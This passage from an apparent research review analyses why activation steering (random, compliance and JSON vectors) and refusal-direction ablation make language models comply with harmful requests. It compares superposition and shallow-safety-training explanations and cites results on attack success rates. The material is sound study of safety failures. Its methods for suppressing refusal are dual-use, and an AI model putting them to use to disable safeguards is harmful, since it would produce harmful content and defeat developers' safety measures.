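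Liu and colleagues confirmed that overlaps shrink in real models as m grows. They examined four open-weight model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the overlaps between the directions in each model's output matrix, which has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the power of 1 that their toy model predicts under strong superposition.

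The geometric result is less informative than it looks because randomly scattered directions would also produce it, since the mean squared cosine between random vectors is exactly 1/m. The match with prediction error is better evidence that overlap hurts a model's performance. But neither result is about refusal or the middle layers where steering is most effective.

The available evidence on refusal does not show that wider models are safer. Llama-3.1-70B is twice as wide as the 8B model, yet random vectors broke about a quarter of its refusals in a separate experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, compared with 5.7% for the much narrower Falcon3-7B. This comparison is not a fair test of width, because the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model and the two families had different safety training. Steering has also had steeper effects in larger Qwen models than in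 smaller ones.

Training may also leave wider models with a smaller margin, because they have less ordinary interference to withstand. The failure rate could then stay the same as width increases, even if superposition causes the interference. This would make the superposition view much harder to test, because researchers would need to measure the margin and the overlap in the same models and steer them all at the same relative strength.

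### Side effects on other behaviours

Superposition is a claim about how models store features in general, so if it causes the interference, steering should disturb many behaviours, not only refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *SteeringSafety*, using 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination (false or unsupported statements), social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

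The interventions had five targets: suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination and reducing two kinds of bias. For each target, the researchers tried five steering methods. Three used difference-in-means vectors and two used the main direction of variation in the activations. Some added the direction, while others ablated it. Siu and colleagues then calculated what they call entanglement:

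E = √( (1/n) Σ_k (y′_k − y_k)² )

Here y_k and y′_k are the model's scores on dataset k before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target area. Squaring the changes makes improvements count as much as losses.

Social behaviours (such as flattery and favouring particular brands) and normative judgement (moral and political questions) changed most, whatever the target. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Some individual changes were far larger. Scores for social behaviour fell by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%.

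Steering a different behaviour also interfered with refusal. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered to stop contradicting the text in its prompt, it complied with some harmful requests and agreed with toxic statements more often. This happened even when the researchers applied the steering vector only to prompts that resembled the intended ones. Steering also disturbs behaviours other than refusal, as the superposition view requires.

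The uneven pattern is harder to interpret, because if features overlapped at random, there would be no obvious reason for reasoning to be less affected. Perhaps reasoning has wider margins or relies on more redundant features, but the benchmark doesn't test this. The choice of vectors may also have limited the effect on reasoning. The researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount, and when they dropped this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Multiple-choice scoring may also hide changes in reasoning, as it can on MMLU, but it can't be the whole explanation, since scores changed a good deal on the moral and political tests, which are also multiple-choice.

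Shared meaning could explain some of the side effects without superposition. Refusal and moral judgement both involve recognising harm, so a vector that suppresses one might well affect the other in any model. The shifts in political answers fit superposition better. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B to the left by up to 28% and Llama-3.1-8B to the right by up to 25%. If a connection in meaning caused these shifts, they should usually go the same way, whereas overlaps caused by superposition could differ from model to model. The models also had different training data and steering vectors, so this evidence is only suggestive.

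Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a candidate explanation but say that their experiments do not establish it. Establishing it would require isolating the overlapping components behind each side effect and showing that the steering vector acts on them. Siu and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders for this. A control with random vectors of the same length would also be useful.

The benchmark also offers a little evidence on width. Siu and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Based on width, random overlaps between directions should be about a third smaller in the 7B model than in the 1.5B one. The researchers say the pattern of side effects is consistent across sizes and that the magnitudes depend on each model's starting scores. They report no steady decline in side effects as the models get wider.

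### Interference before safety training

If superposition causes the interference, the overlaps should exist before safety training. They do, at least in the output matrices that Liu and colleagues examined, which come from models without refusal training (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia). But because these models were never trained to refuse, studying them cannot show whether the overlaps are enough to disrupt a trained refusal.

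Researchers could test this view directly by steering a pretrained model and the chat model trained from it along the same harmless features. They could then compare the side effects on behaviours that both models have, such as continuing in the same language or keeping to a format. If superposition causes the interference, the side effects should be similar in both models. If the chat model were instead stable in everything except refusal, its safety training would be a more likely cause.

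### Why such small overlaps would break refusal

The main objection to the superposition view is that it explains why some overlap exists but not why such a small overlap breaks refusal. A network in superposition has to tolerate small overlaps, because they are present on every input. By chance alone, an activation of length 1 has a component of about 0.016 along any fixed direction, which is larger than the typical shift of 0.012 from the random push in the illustration. If margins were around 0.02, the ordinary content of a harmful request should sometimes break refusal without any steering. But every unsteered model that Korznikov and colleagues tested refused all 100 requests.

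The toy models suggest that networks learn to avoid damaging interference between features that often occur together, but have little reason to avoid it between features that rarely do. Training may therefore have protected refusal from interference by features that usually accompany harmful requests, but not by other features. Steering can add one of these other features, and at an unusual strength. If 50 perpendicular features of equal strength make up an activation of length 1, each has a length of 0.14, so a steering vector of length 0.75 is more than five times as strong as any of them.

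If this reply is right, features that rarely accompany harmful requests should break more refusals than equally strong features that often accompany them. This would not follow from general disturbance. Researchers could check the prediction by counting how often each of the 1,000 SAE features in *The Rogue Scalpel* is active on harmful requests.

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition can make a network fragile. They attacked their toy networks with carefully chosen changes to the input, about a tenth of its average length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The attacks changed many input features at once so that their small overlaps with one target feature added up. Steering acts on h, after the compression. There, the most damaging push of a given length against a feature points opposite that feature's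 direction, with or without superposition. The result therefore supports superposition as an explanation for attacks through the prompt more than for steering.

Even if the reply is right, superposition alone cannot determine how easily refusal fails, because the overlap sets only the size of the shift. Whether that shift breaks refusal depends on the margin and on which directions the later layers use, and training can change both. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to begin its refusals in more varied ways can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove by ablation, even though the model's width stays the same.

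## The view that safety training causes the interference

On the training view, refusal is fragile because safety training makes only a small, concentrated change to a model that could otherwise comply. Even adding an unrelated direction to the model's activations can then stop it from refusing. If this is right, models of the same width but with different safety training should differ in how easily they lose their refusals, and better training should make refusals harder to break.

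### Refusal in the first few words

The idea that safety training changes mainly the opening of an answer comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer y to a request x is a product of two factors:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂, y₃, … | x, y₁)

Here y₁ is the answer's first token. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone. The model then almost never begins a harmful answer, but it would still continue one that had begun.

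To look for this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. At each token of a set of harmful answers, they measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ_v p_chat(v) log (p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

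The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both families, D was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions for the rest of it were similar to the base model's.

Refusals also nearly always begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama 2 base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed by making the model start one.

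Standard training methods teach a model little beyond starting its answer with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful text and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once its answers to harmful requests nearly always start with a refusal, training rarely penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

A harmless steering vector would easily disrupt a shallow refusal, because it would only have to make some other opening more likely than the usual one. Qi and colleagues tested random sampling, another untargeted disturbance, but not steering. When they sampled answers under many different randomness settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful compliance rate of 54.9%.

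They then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half the cases, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to learn to stop partway. The rate under varied sampling fell to 11.3%. The model also became much less likely to continue a harmful answer after its first five tokens (2.8%, down from 42.1%) or its first 40 (4.5%, down from 57.0%). Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

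This is good evidence that training affects how well refusals withstand disturbance, since the model's width stayed the same. It doesn't show that the extra training would protect against steering, which can affect every token of an answer. Researchers could test this by steering the original and retrained models with the same random vectors.

Training on harmless data is a closer parallel to harmless steering. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strongest for the first five tokens of a response, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. Much of the interference in Llama therefore came from changes to how its responses began. The Gemma chat model lost almost no refusals even without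 the penalty, so the effect varies between models.

Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adds stages to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. In total, the staged version reduced the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version's average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's measure, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

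A model whose refusals are shallow can still recognize harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is weak at ordinary words but strong when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A steering vector may therefore prevent a refusal without removing the model's recognition of harm. This would fit the steered answers in *The Rogue Scalpel* that opened with a disclaimer and then complied.

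### Why a repeated opening concentrates refusal

The uniform openings of refusals may also explain why refusal depends so heavily on one direction in activation space. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets derives how training on the first token of a refusal changes a model's activations.

Let h be the last layer's activation just before the reply begins. The model computes a score for every token, o = Wᵀh + b, and converts the scores into probabilities p. Each column w_k of W is the output vector of one token. If the refusal in a training example begins with token r, the loss on that token is

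ℓ = −log p(r) = −o_r + log Σ_k exp(o_k)

The derivative of ℓ with respect to the scores is p − e_r, where e_r has a 1 in position r and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is

g = W(p − e_r) = Wp − w_r

Wp is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Training reduces the loss by moving against the gradient, so it moves h towards w_r and away from Wp. If every refusal begins with the first token of "I'm sorry", every example moves h towards the same w_r, whether the request was about fraud or weapons. These updates point in similar directions unless the Wp terms differ enough to separate them.

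Labunets measures this alignment with the stable rank. For a matrix M with one row per example and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure its extent along perpendicular directions,

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 when all the rows lie on one line and m when they spread equally over m perpendicular directions.

The calculation is simple for the target matrix E, whose rows are the vectors e_r. If token k begins c_k of the N refusals, EᵀE is a diagonal matrix with the counts c_k as its entries. These counts are the squared singular values of E. They add up to N, so

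sr(E) = N / max c_k = 1 / (largest first-token frequency)

The stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. Sixteen equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 16, but if one of them begins half of all refusals, the stable rank is 2. Both of Llama-2-7B-Chat's usual refusal openings start with "I", so training data with the same openings would have a stable rank of at most 1/0.961, or 1.04.

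The stable rank of the gradients can differ from that of the targets, because the gradients also depend on the model's predictions and output vectors, and they change as they pass back to earlier layers. If a layer transformed every example's gradient by the same invertible matrix, the stable rank could change by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. In a real transformer, the transformation depends on the prompt, so this bound is only a guide.

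Labunets therefore measured the gradients in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. The experiment paired 80 harmful requests with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings, without changing the model. More openings gave gradients with a higher stable rank. The stable rank was on average 2.3 times as high in layer 7 as in layer 15, so the variety reached the middle layers, where the refusal direction has its strongest effect.

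### Refusal at each stage of OLMo's training

The developers of OLMo released the model at several stages of training, so Labunets could check when a working refusal direction appears. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers, and DPO then trains it to favour better answers. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, produces the Instruct model.

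The base model refused almost none of 60 harmful requests, and ablating its difference-in-means vector had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly every request, and ablation removed some of these refusals. Ablation was considerably more effective in the DPO, RLVR and Instruct versions.

Stable rank does not explain why the later versions were easier to ablate. From SFT onwards, the stable ranks of the refusal activations were similar, and the refusal vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The stages also differ in data and number of training steps, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

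Labunets also tested whether training on refusals moves activations along the refusal direction. For each harmful request, the method takes one small training step on the first token of an answer and records the change in the activation:

Δh ≈ −η J Jᵀ g

Here η is the step size and J describes how the activation depends on the model's weights. In layer 7, steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. Across seven sets of prompts, the main axis of the refusal updates had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, about 25 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. The updates and the refusal activations both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

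The result for random words suggests how an unrelated push could weaken refusal. When a model is about to begin a refusal with "I", nearly all the probability is on that token, so Wp is close to the output vector w_I. A step towards some other word r then moves h roughly along w_r − w_I. Whatever r is, the −w_I term pushes h away from the usual refusal, so training the model to begin with almost any other word makes it less likely to refuse. A harmless steering vector that favours a different opening could have the same effect, and vectors for formats such as JSON do shift the first token.

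The match between updates and refusal activations is weaker evidence about how refusal arose. Labunets calculated the updates in the finished Instruct model, after it had learned to refuse. These updates show where more refusal training would push the activations, but the direction may not have formed that way. In layer 7, the remaining directions of variation also matched the refusal activations about as well for random words as for refusals. The match was clearly better for refusals only in layer 15.

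### Fine-tuning with one to sixteen openings

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. Labunets trained separate copies of the Instruct model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Depending on the copy, the training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal or nearly equal numbers, so the stable rank of the target matrix ranged from 1 to about 13. Labunets compared the earliest version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions, so the copies started from similar refusal rates.

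More varied openings raised the stable rank of the refusal activations, mainly in the middle and late layers, and made ablation less effective. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation during training was 55 percentage points in the copy with eight openings and 37.5 points in the copy with sixteen. The copies are not perfectly matched, because they needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, and the effect of ablation peaked only briefly. Still, the questions and the original model were the same throughout, so the variety of openings is the most likely cause.

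The experiment covers one model with 1 billion parameters, a small set of English prompts and SFT alone. Labunets also calculated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours ablation. Removing several directions might still defeat the more varied refusals. Most importantly for interference, Labunets tested only the removal of the refusal direction, and did not test whether random or formatting vectors break fewer refusals after varied training.

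Varied refusal openings may not reduce the interference. Stable rank describes how much the refusal signal differs between requests, not how large the refusal margin is for any one of them. A random vector has the same typical component along every direction, so its chance of breaking a given refusal does not depend on whether other refusals use the same direction. If a refusal breaks whenever its signal falls by more than its margin, varied openings would not change the average failure rate under random steering unless they also widened the margins.

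Varied openings should, however, make it rarer for one vector to break many refusals. If all requests share a refusal direction, a vector that points against it weakens every refusal. If requests use different directions, the failures should be closer to independent, and the number of broken refusals should vary less between vectors than it did in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Steering Labunets's five copies with the same set of random vectors would show whether varied training reduces the average number of refusals a vector breaks, the spread between vectors, or neither.

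### Refusal before safety training

Some models refuse harmful requests even before safety training, which suggests that the training view needs revising. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, ablating the refusal direction removed most of these refusals, even when the direction came from the chat model. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

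Arditi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running base models on harmful and harmless prompts. The activations for harmful prompts already pointed strongly along the chat model's refusal direction, while those for harmless prompts did not. Safety training may therefore have connected an existing representation to refusal.

But the "base" models may not have been free of safety influences. Readers of *Base LLMs Refuse Too* pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its pretraining data. Qwen2's developers had added instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models; Qwen2 is the successor to Qwen 1.5. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but often bluntly, and ablation made little difference. When the researchers steered it to refuse, it often responded that it did not understand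 the request or could not help.

Refusal in base models also depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of the requests in a plain conversation format. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. A base model predicts how the text will continue, and assistants in texts often turn down harmful requests.

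The OLMo base model almost never refuses, but this doesn't contradict these results. The model is small, and Labunets used different requests and another language model as a judge, whereas Kissane and colleagues counted standard refusal phrases at the start of answers. Labunets also notes that the base model could have other refusal mechanisms, even though the difference-in-means method found no working direction.

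Even if training strengthens an existing mechanism, it may also change the mechanism's direction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base model of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT model and Meta's Instruct model, both trained from it. They calculated a refusal direction for each model and measured how often the models refused 100 harmful requests.

| Model | No intervention | Own direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated |
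|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models, and ablating it hardly affected how often those two models refused. Adding it to harmless requests made the SFT model refuse 85% of them but the Instruct model only 8%. By contrast, directions that distinguish true statements from false ones were very similar in all three models and worked when Du and colleagues transferred them between models. Training therefore changed refusal much more than the representation of truth.

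In the table, as in the OLMo results, ablation was much more effective in the Instruct model than in the SFT model. However, the two Llama models come from different developers, so the difference may not be due to the later stages of training.

These results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues, who mainly moved directions from chat models to base models. Du and colleagues found that this transfer works, but that transfer from base models to chat models often fails. The low cosine similarity is harder to reconcile with the result from Arditi and colleagues. If harmful and harmless requests already differ along the chat model's direction in the base model, the base model's own difference-in-means vector must include that difference. Perhaps other differences dominate the base model's vector, or the vectors Du and colleagues selected came from different layers or token positions.

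Refusal in base models is evidence that safety training doesn't create refusal from nothing. Safety training could still determine how strongly refusal depends on particular directions and how much disturbance it can withstand.

### Different training methods on the same models

If training shapes refusal, different methods should produce different results from the same base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that reason about safety before deciding, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

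Each method gave a different refusal direction, and all of them differed from the base model's. In every model, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. The first words of training answers may shape refusal, which would explain this pattern because an answer that starts with reasoning doesn't start with a stock refusal. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

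The methods also differed in how well refusals withstood attack. On 420 prompts that included several kinds of attack, the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled because ORPO used a different set of training prompts. After ORPO, Llama also refused 34.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 59.6% after SFT.

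The side effects of steering also seemed to depend on the training method. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama towards refusal at a moderate strength, its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% if it had been trained with SFT and from 28.5% to 11.5% if it had been trained with ORPO, but only from 31.5% to 24.5% if it had been trained with reasoning. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed with any method, so the side effects also depended on the model.

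The differences in Llama may not reflect lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and scores well below that suggest the steered model often failed to give a valid answer. The experiment also steered only along refusal directions, so it shows that steering refusal can interfere with another ability but does not test whether harmless vectors interfere with refusal.

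### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Safety training might protect refusal from interference if it changed parts of the model that other learning did not use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this separation in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. The k directions in which the weights had changed most, the columns of a matrix U, formed the alignment subspace.

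They then trained the aligned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. From each new weight update Δ, they kept only the part inside the alignment subspace:

Δ′ = U Uᵀ Δ

For comparison, they did the same with random subspaces of equal size. Both kinds of subspace contained about the same share of each update's squared length, but the part in the alignment subspace had a larger effect on both useful and harmful learning. It improved arithmetic more when the update came from mathematics problems, and made answers more harmful when the update came from harmful data.

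A more realistic test used a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful data. Removing the alignment subspace from the update reduced both harmfulness and the gain in arithmetic. It lowered arithmetic accuracy more than removing random directions did, without reducing harmfulness any faster. If safety had its own subspace, removing it should have reduced harmfulness while leaving most of the arithmetic gain.

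The amplification was slightly uneven. In the three Qwen models trained on the mixture, keeping only the top half of the alignment directions preserved 41% to 45% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 19% to 27% for random directions. The advantage over random directions was smaller for arithmetic and disappeared in the 7B model. The differences in harmfulness are small on the five-point scale, and the removal test did not show a similar separation between harm and usefulness.

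Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with those on two equally large sets of harmful prompts. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the main directions of activation for two sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the sets use the same directions (or one set's directions lie entirely within the other's) and 0 if all their directions are perpendicular. Mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would, and in some cases more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

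This result isn't evidence against a refusal direction. If two sets each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 0.99, even if the remaining one is the refusal direction. Two sets can also have an overlap of 1 and still be easy to tell apart, as when one set's activations are at r and the other's are at −r, on the same line. The test shows that harmful prompts do not occupy a large separate region of activation space, but a single direction could still separate them from harmless prompts.

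The experiments give only limited support to the view that safety training causes the interference. Safety training and other learning change overlapping parts of the weights, which may help explain why further training on harmless data weakens refusal. But this overlap does not seem to depend on the safety training method, since Ponkshe and colleagues got much the same results when they used DPO alone.

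The results don't clearly support superposition either. Random packing of many features would produce overlaps close to chance, but the main directions of the different weight updates overlapped well above chance. This is not strong evidence against superposition, because superposition is a theory about activations rather than weight updates.

The results best fit the narrower version of the disturbance view, in which changes along a few sensitive directions strongly affect many behaviours. Azizi and colleagues found such directions for steering vectors, but nobody has shown that they correspond to the sensitive directions in the weights. If they do, a harmless steering vector could weaken refusal by changing computations that refusal shares with the model's other abilities.

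## Why compliance and formatting vectors weaken refusal

Developers are more likely to steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, or to answer in a format that other software can read, than to steer it with a random vector. *Steering Externalities* examines a compliance vector, which serves the first purpose, and a vector that makes a model answer in JSON, a text format for structured data. The researchers built both vectors from harmless requests, but each vector made three chat models answer harmful requests more often.

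### Building the two vectors

For the compliance vector, the researchers took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. They paired each instruction with the start of a refusal and with the start of a helpful answer. A request to punctuate a sentence, for example, appeared once with a polite refusal. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, to get a direction that separates refusals from helpful answers. A line can point either way, so they chose the sign that increases compliance:

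v_comply = −v_refusal

They added this vector in nine layers, from about the middle of the network onwards.

The JSON vector is a difference in means. The researchers took 400 questions from IFEval, a test of instruction following, and ran each one with and without a request for JSON ("List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format"). They averaged the difference between the two activations at the last token of the prompt and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction u. They steered in a single layer, with a strength c that depends on the activation:

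h′ = h + c u, where c = z̄ − u · h

Here z̄ is the average component along u for prompts that ask for JSON. Since u has length one, u · h′ = u · h + c = z̄, so steering sets the component along u to that average, whatever it was before. On the questions used to build the vector, the average push equals the average shift along u that asking for JSON causes.

Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless Alpaca prompts from 9% to 6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2% to 0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B-it. The JSON vector raised the share of answers that were valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

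### Harmful answers to direct requests

The researchers then gave each model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and a classifier judged the answers. These are the harmful compliance rates without any attack:

| Model | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 16% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2% | 38.5% | 20% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% |

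Under automated attack, the rate was 71% to 77% without steering and 79.5% to 94.25% with it.

The side effects were much larger than the benefits. In Llama 3, compliance steering prevented two refusals per 100 harmless prompts but led to 146 more harmful answers across 400 harmful requests. JSON steering also raised the number of harmful answers in Llama 2 from none to 46, an increase too large to be noise.

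The JSON effect looks weaker on SorryBench, a second set of harmful requests, and its size depends on the judge. According to a small classifier trained to detect rejections, JSON steering lowered the refusal rate by 10 points in Llama 2, 2 points in Llama 3 and 15 points in Gemma. According to a language model fine-tuned to judge SorryBench answers, the drops were only 4, 3 and 5 points. Even without steering, Llama 3 refused 25% of the requests according to the classifier and 86% according to the language model. The classifier may miss refusals in an unusual form, including those written as JSON. That would not explain the HarmBench results, because the HarmBench judge checks for harmful content rather than missing refusals. Llama 3 showed the largest JSON effect on HarmBench but almost none on SorryBench, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on the requests or on how the judge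 defines failure.

According to the abstract of the version accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference, *Steering Externalities* also covers vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, which can weaken safety too.

### The compliance vector as direct opposition

The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its effect on refusal isn't interference from an unrelated direction. The requests used to build it were harmless, but the contrasting replies differed in whether they were refusals. The data didn't distinguish unnecessary refusals from necessary ones, and the vector suppressed both.

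The choice of steering strength probably made the effect larger. The researchers tuned the strength on Llama 3 to keep the quality of harmless answers at its original level while keeping refusals of harmful SorryBench questions low. They therefore selected the strength partly for the side effect they later measured, which a developer who wanted to keep those refusals would not have done.

In a preliminary experiment, a vector built from a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful prompts kept the benefit on harmless requests and weakened safety less than the original vector did. We would expect this result if the original vector weakened safety because its data included no requests that the model should refuse.

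Safety training also matters, even when a vector opposes refusal directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR, a version of Llama 3 with additional safety training, gave a harmful answer to one of 50 requests when steered. At the ordinary version's rate of 38.5%, it would have given about 19. The two models have the same width, so superposition is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave three harmful answers to 50 requests under the same kind of steering.

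### Two ways in which JSON could displace a refusal

The JSON vector is the better test of interference because JSON has no obvious connection with refusal. One explanation for its effect is that it overlaps with a direction the model uses to detect harm. Suppose the model computes a harmfulness score ⟨w, h⟩, the dot product of the activation h with some direction w, and refuses when the score is high enough. Adding αv shifts the score by α⟨w, v⟩. If this shift is negative and larger in size than the refusal margin, the model treats a harmful request as harmless. For the JSON vector, the shift is c⟨w, u⟩. The overlap could be an accident of superposition, or the model might have learned to associate JSON with harmless work because requests for it usually come with ordinary technical tasks.

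The other explanation is competition at the output, and it needs no overlap with harmfulness at all. A reply can begin with only one token, and a JSON object begins with an opening bracket rather than "I'm sorry". Suppose steering raises the bracket's score by δ and leaves the scores of all other tokens alone. The probability of the usual refusal opening then falls from p_r to

p_r′ = p_r / (1 + p_b(e^δ − 1))

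where p_b is the bracket's original probability. If the model would have begun with the refusal 98% of the time and with a bracket 0.01% of the time, a δ of 12 cuts the refusal's probability to about 6% and raises the bracket's to about 94%. A model that always picks the most probable token would switch once δ exceeded ln(0.98/0.0001), or about 9.2. The model recognises the harm in the request as well as it did before, but it no longer starts its reply in the usual way.

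A model whose answer starts with an opening bracket can still refuse by putting the refusal inside a JSON object. To do so, it must be able to refuse after an unfamiliar opening, which shallow safety training does little to teach. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) mention in *OPIUM* that steering towards a language can produce safe refusals in that language, so displacing the usual English words doesn't always produce a harmful answer.

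Steering towards JSON gave Llama 3 the smallest gain in valid JSON (6 points) but the largest rise in harmful answers (18 points), while Llama 2 and Gemma gained 12 or 13 points in valid JSON and about 12 points in harmful answers. This suggests that competition isn't the only cause, because if it were, refusals should weaken most in the models that the vector pushes hardest towards JSON. But three models are too few to settle the matter, and the gain in valid JSON is a poor measure of how hard the vector pushes. The unsteered models already wrote valid JSON 61% to 69% of the time, so most of the test prompts presumably asked for it. The vector has much more room to change the opening of a response when a harmful request never mentions JSON.

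### Evidence from the first tokens

The researchers favour a combination of the two explanations, in which steering makes harmful requests look more harmless to the model and also moves probability away from refusal openings. Their main evidence for the shift away from refusal openings is the token-by-token KL divergence between the original and steered models' predictions. They measured it on 125 harmful answers written by another model and on ordinary answers to Alpaca prompts. In both Llama 3 and Gemma, and for both vectors, the divergence was largest at the first few tokens and then fell quickly.

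This shows that steering changes the start of a reply most. Both explanations predict this result, overlap because a model that misclassifies a harmful request as harmless will also open its reply differently. The divergence measures how much the prediction changes but doesn't identify which tokens become more likely. In the bracket example above, the divergence at the first token is about 2.85, and it would have been exactly the same if the same probability had moved to "Sure" instead, from the same starting point.

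The later fall in divergence is also hard to interpret. Both models processed the same finished answers, so after a few words the preceding text strongly indicated how each answer would continue. By the fortieth token of a harmful answer in ordinary prose, a model is unlikely to predict a refusal or a JSON bracket, with or without steering. A random vector might well produce the same early peak.

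In the steered outputs that the researchers examined, the first token often set a positive tone or began a JSON structure where the unsteered model had refused. These examples were selected, so they show that steering can displace a refusal but not how often it does. The average probabilities of a bracket, a usual refusal opening and an agreeable opening such as "Sure" across all 400 requests would be far more informative than the divergence.

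### Evidence from the activations

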